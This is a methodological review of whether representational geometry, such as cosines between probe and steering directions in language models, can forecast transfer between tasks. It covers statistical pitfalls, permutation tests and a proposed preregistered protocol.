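Forecasting transfer means predicting whether the source's direction will work on the target before anyone tries it. A researcher would need to fix the geometric measure, layer and threshold in advance, use no labels from the target, and check the predictions on whole task families not used to set the rule. Most studies instead compute geometry and transfer for the same tasks, then look for a relationship between the two measurements. Two studies from 2026 come closer, but one predicts individual errors rather than transfer between tasks, and the other tests for transfer without predicting it.

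### Three arguments with a missing premise

**Similar directions, so transfer will succeed**

- The source's and the target's directions have a high cosine.
- *Missing:* the target's own direction works, and what makes it work lies in the part that the two directions share.
- Therefore the source's direction will work on the target.

For steering, the missing premise is often false. Nadaf found that, depending on the model, 35 to 78% of cases with a cosine above 0.80 had an accuracy below 0.40. Most of the vectors in these cases reached Nadaf's minimum accuracy on their own wording, but that minimum was only 10%.

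**Dissimilar directions, so transfer will fail**

- The two directions have a low cosine.
- *Missing:* only directions close to the target's own can work on the target.
- Therefore the source's direction will fail on the target.

The science direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed for Qwen was at least 80 degrees from the biology direction, yet it raised accuracy on biology by 20 points. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports a similar case for steering, in which a vector in Gemma 3 12B worked on other question sets without aligning with their vectors. A low cosine may also be an error, since noise shrinks cosines.

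**Transfer failed, so nothing is shared**

- A probe trained on the source does badly on the target.
- *Missing:* training on the source would have found any direction that the tasks share.
- Therefore the tasks share no direction.

Yoo and Skapars improved their role-play probe's performance on insider-trading reports by restricting it to components chosen without target data, so the original probe had failed to capture something useful. Because they did not intervene on those components, this counterexample applies only to probe transfer.

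### Why 42 pairs are not 42 observations

Seven tasks give 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs of source and target, but the pairs are not independent. If one task's probe is poor because it had little training data, its cosines with the other six probes will probably all be low, and it will do badly on the other tasks. One poor probe then produces six points that seem to confirm a link between cosine and transfer. The cosine is also the same in both directions, so the 42 pairs have only 21 different cosines.

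An ordinary p-value doesn't account for this. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between cosine and probe transfer across seven datasets. A correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.00004 with 42 independent observations, but 0.16 with seven. Neither is exactly right for this design, but the p-value clearly depends heavily on what counts as an observation.

Nadaf's steering results show how misleading such p-values can be. In the base version of Mistral, cosine and transfer had a correlation of −0.199, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, the correlation was +0.126, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵¹. These p-values make the evidence for opposite relationships look overwhelming because each is calculated as if more than 10,000 measurements on just 12 tasks were independent.

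Permuting the task labels solves this problem:

1. Arrange the cosines in a 7 × 7 table, and the transfer scores in another.
2. Compute the correlation between the matching entries, leaving out the diagonal.
3. Shuffle the seven task names on the cosine table, moving each task's whole row and column together, and recompute the correlation.
4. Repeat this for all 7! = 5,040 orderings. The p-value is the share of orderings, including the true one, whose correlation is at least as high as the true one's.

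Each shuffled table keeps the dependence among its entries. A task with six low cosines still has six low cosines, but they are now paired with another task's transfer scores. Raj applied this test to steering between behaviours. Ecologists use it to compare genetic and geographical distances between species, and Nili and colleagues include a version for comparing brain recordings with models.

With few tasks, the test can't give strong evidence. Cai and colleagues reported an R² of 0.91 between alignment and training transfer, based on the six possible pairs of four science topics. Treating the pairs as independent gives a p-value of 0.003. But four topics have only 24 orderings, so a test that permutes the topic labels could not give a p-value below 1/24, about 0.04.

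Even a small p-value from this test applies only to the tasks in the study. To support a claim about other tasks, the analysis has to treat the tasks as a sample. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, do this for experimental conditions in neuroscience. They resample whole conditions rather than pairs, and hold out whole conditions when fitting. Their cross-validation needs at least six conditions, because each half must contain enough pairs to compare. If we split seven tasks into groups of three and four, only 9 of the 21 unordered pairs fall within a group. The other 12 link a task used for fitting to one used for testing, so we have to discard them.

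### Correlations within and across families

A correlation over all pairs can come entirely from differences between targets. Suppose every probe scores about 0.9 on an easy target and 0.6 on a hard one. A measure that only separates the easy target from the hard one will correlate well with transfer overall, but it won't help a user choose among six probes for the hard target. To test whether a measure helps with that choice, a researcher has to compute the correlation separately for each target.

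Simpson's paradox is the extreme case, but an overall correlation near zero can also hide large differences between tasks. In base Llama, Nadaf's overall correlation was +0.01, but the correlations for individual tasks ranged from −0.51 to +0.28. The −0.51 is probably noise, because steering barely worked on that task. The correlation for the same task can also differ between models. For naming capitals, it was −0.27 in base Gemma and +0.28 in the instruction-tuned Mistral.

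The correlations within targets aren't enough either, because someone deciding whether to trust a lie detector on a new kind of lie needs to know whether it will work at all, not just whether it will do better than other probes. A study should therefore report both correlations.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

A researcher who computes the correlation at every layer and reports the highest one will find a relationship even where none exists. With seven independent observations and 32 independent layers, the highest correlation has a median of about 0.77 by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still be large.

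*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they choose which part of a brain recording to analyse. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) studies a remedy in which researchers choose the time window from an average over all conditions, which hides the difference under test. For probes, a researcher could choose the layer by accuracy on the source, or include the choice in the permutation test by picking the best layer again for each of the 5,040 orderings.

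### Explaining transfer and forecasting it

A measure is useless for forecasting transfer if computing it requires data that the forecaster lacks, even if the measure explains known transfer well.

| Measure | Kind of transfer | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine between probes | Probe | Labelled examples |
| Cosine weighted by the target's covariance | Probe | Labelled examples |
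| Cosine between steering vectors | Steering | Prompts that do and do not show the behaviour |
| Alignment score of Cai and colleagues | Training | A model already trained on the target |
| Overlap between source and target activations | Any | Unlabelled text |
| The source direction's success on the source | Any | Nothing |

Like the weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues, the plain cosine needs target labels, because without them there is no target probe to compare. The alignment score of Cai and colleagues also needs a model trained on the target, and anyone who has one no longer needs to know whether training on something else would have helped.

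The same paper contains a real forecast, but of training collapse rather than transfer. During the first 50 training steps, Cai and colleagues identify the directions along which the original model's activations vary most. They then set a warning threshold for the share of the change caused by training that lies along those directions. In runs that later collapsed, this share rose before the scores visibly fell.

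Researchers have also used geometry to forecast which model will cope better with new data. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compares two versions of a model using only measurements on familiar data. Its rule predicts that a version will do better on new data if it is higher on two geometric quantities by more than the measurement error. Otherwise the rule makes no prediction. The geometric quantities predicted the better version substantially better than accuracy on familiar data did. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses a similar design with image classifiers. Neither paper forecasts whether a direction will carry over from one task to another within a model.

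### A protocol for forecasting

A convincing test would have five parts.

1. **Fix the rule.** Before measuring any transfer, write down the kind of transfer, the measure, the layer, the threshold, and what counts as success, such as an AUROC of at least 0.8. The rule for choosing the layer has to suit the kind of transfer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), probes on Gemma 2 2B were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the layer where the probe did best had almost no effect.
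2. **Use no target labels.** Unlabelled text and activations from the target are allowed. Labels come in only after the researcher has recorded the forecasts, to check them.
3. **Hold out whole families.** With seven families, set the threshold on the 30 ordered pairs that do not involve the held-out family, then forecast the 12 that do. Repeat this for each family. If families share a prompt format, hold out the format too.
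4. **Compare with simple baselines.** One baseline is the source direction's success on the source, which predicted steering transfer far better than the cosine did in Nadaf's study. Another is the similarity of the texts themselves, such as how many words they share. If geometry does no better than these, there is no reason to look at activations.
5. **Report errors in both directions.** If 30 of 42 pairs fail, always predicting failure is right 71% of the time but misses every success. The two errors also have different costs. A false forecast of success could leave a lie detector in use where it doesn't work, while a false forecast of failure only leads to unnecessary labelling.

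Seven families are barely enough to show that the geometric forecast is better than the baseline. If the two were equally good, the geometric forecast would still be more accurate on at least six of the seven families about 6% of the time.

Research on transferability metrics, which are meant to predict which existing model will adapt best to a new dataset, shows why step 1 matters. According to *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026), a comparison of these metrics across 715,000 experimental variations found that small changes in the setup changed which metric looked best. The target dataset and the method of scoring mattered most. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022), one metric consistently beat another on a dataset of street scenes, whatever the candidate models, but the result did not hold across target datasets.

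Recording predictions in advance also makes it clear when they are wrong. Before running experiments, Nadaf wrote down a range for the steering accuracy on each of the 12 tasks, based on the type of task rather than geometry. All 12 averages were above their ranges. Nadaf expected steering to fail at capitalising a word and predicted an accuracy of 0 to 0.05, but the average was 0.47.

### Predicting errors on new kinds of rewriting

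Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, come close to the third step of this protocol. They predict when rewording a question will turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. They used six kinds of rewriting, such as adding irrelevant information, on 500 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. The risk score is a logistic regression on three numbers:

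- the margin, which is how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to its closest rival on the original question
- the distance between the activations for the original and the rewritten question at the start of a short window of layers
- the gain, which is the distance at the end of the window divided by the distance at the start

For each test, they held out one kind of rewriting and a fifth of the questions, along with all other rewrites of those questions. They later applied the score, without refitting it, to new rewrites of questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading. The table gives AUROCs for predicting which rewrites would cause an error.

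| Model | Test | Errors | Margin alone | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Held-out kinds of rewriting | 193 | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Held-out kinds of rewriting | 185 | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3 32B | ReClor | 15 | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B | ReClor | 14 | – | 0.934 |

Hu and colleagues also tested the score on 241 MMLU questions they had not used before, searching for risky rewrites without looking at the model's answers to them. The model got 20% of the selected rewrites wrong, compared with 2.5% of rewrites that the score rated as low-risk.

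The MMLU results are probably somewhat too good, because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same data. In Qwen, the AUROC was 0.953 for the window ending at layer 54, but 0.923 at layer 52 and 0.916 at layer 56. When they applied the score from Qwen to Gemma, the AUROC was 0.900 with the layers that had worked best in Gemma and 0.811 with layers at the same relative depth as Qwen's.

On ReClor, where they had fixed both the score and the layers, the full score did worse than the margin alone in Qwen. With only 15 errors, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the order could easily change in a larger sample. A version that used the final distance instead of the gain reached 0.978, but they developed it after seeing the first result. The original score also predicted an error rate of 10% when the true rate was 2.5%, so an alarm with its threshold set on MMLU would probably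 have gone off too often.

The score has limited use as a forecast of transfer. Computing it requires the correct answer to each original question and a run of the model on the rewritten question through layer 54 of 64. Finishing that run to get the model's answer would take little more computation. Hu and colleagues also predict errors on individual questions, not whether a direction found on one task family will work on another.

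Hu and colleagues found no direction that all the errors shared. The score uses only the sizes of the changes in activations, but their direction matters too. For 44 rewrites that had caused errors, the researchers kept the sizes fixed and took part of the direction from a successful rewrite of the same question. This corrected 75% of the errors, compared with about 39% for random directions. The useful direction depended on the question, so a measure that compares one average direction per family would not capture it.

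### A test of steering between symbolic domains

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, fixed many more of the rules in advance. The experiment tested whether steering in Qwen 2.5 7B transferred between three sets of 16 symbols: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The model had to apply one of three operations to a symbol, giving the next symbol, the previous one or the mirror image.

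For each symbol x in the source set, Shan subtracted the activation for one operation from the activation for another, then added the difference to the model's activation for a symbol five places further along in the target set:

Δ(x) = h_source(previous, x) − h_source(next, x)
new activation = h_target(next, x + 5) + Δ(x)

For example, the study could apply the difference for the number 3 to the letter i. If the model is told to give the next letter, j, the intervention should move its answer towards the previous letter, h.

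Shan chose layers 20 and 21 using one part of the data, then tested 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbol sets and operations on a second part, the confirmation data. Before looking at the confirmation data, Shan fixed the combinations, the controls, the rule for choosing layers and the correction for multiple tests. The controls included random vectors of the same length and differences taken from the wrong pair of operations.

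Five combinations passed on the first part and three on the second, but only one passed on both. That combination changed "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters. The intervention produced 55% of the effect of changing the instruction itself, compared with 3% for random vectors and 29% for differences from the wrong operations. Much of the effect was therefore not specific to the operation. Transfer was also uneven, with an advantage over the wrong operations of 37 percentage points in one direction between the two sets and 16 in the other.

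A combination had to pass 12 comparisons, and Shan calculated the p-value from the weakest one. Shan treated the 16 symbols as the independent units and tried all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of flipping the signs of their effects. Only 13 gave a result at least as strong as the real one. Correcting for the 36 combinations gave a p-value of 0.007.

Without the second part of the data, Shan would have reported five successes instead of one. Of the four that did not repeat, two could not be retested because the model no longer performed the operations reliably enough, and the other two were not statistically significant. The same reliability requirement excluded 24 of the 36 combinations from the first test and 30 from the second, so one success in 36 is not an estimate of how often steering transfers.

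The experiment used one model. Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got the same results, which checks the code but not whether the finding holds elsewhere. Shan also recorded the plan in a private log rather than a public registry, so readers can't check that the plan came before the experiment.

Shan did not use geometry to predict which combinations would pass, but the design could accommodate such a test. A researcher could compare the unlabelled activations of the two symbol sets before the intervention, record a forecast for each combination, and check whether the forecasts were more accurate than ones based only on how well the model performs the operations. This would require more combinations that the model can handle reliably, since only six qualified for the second test.
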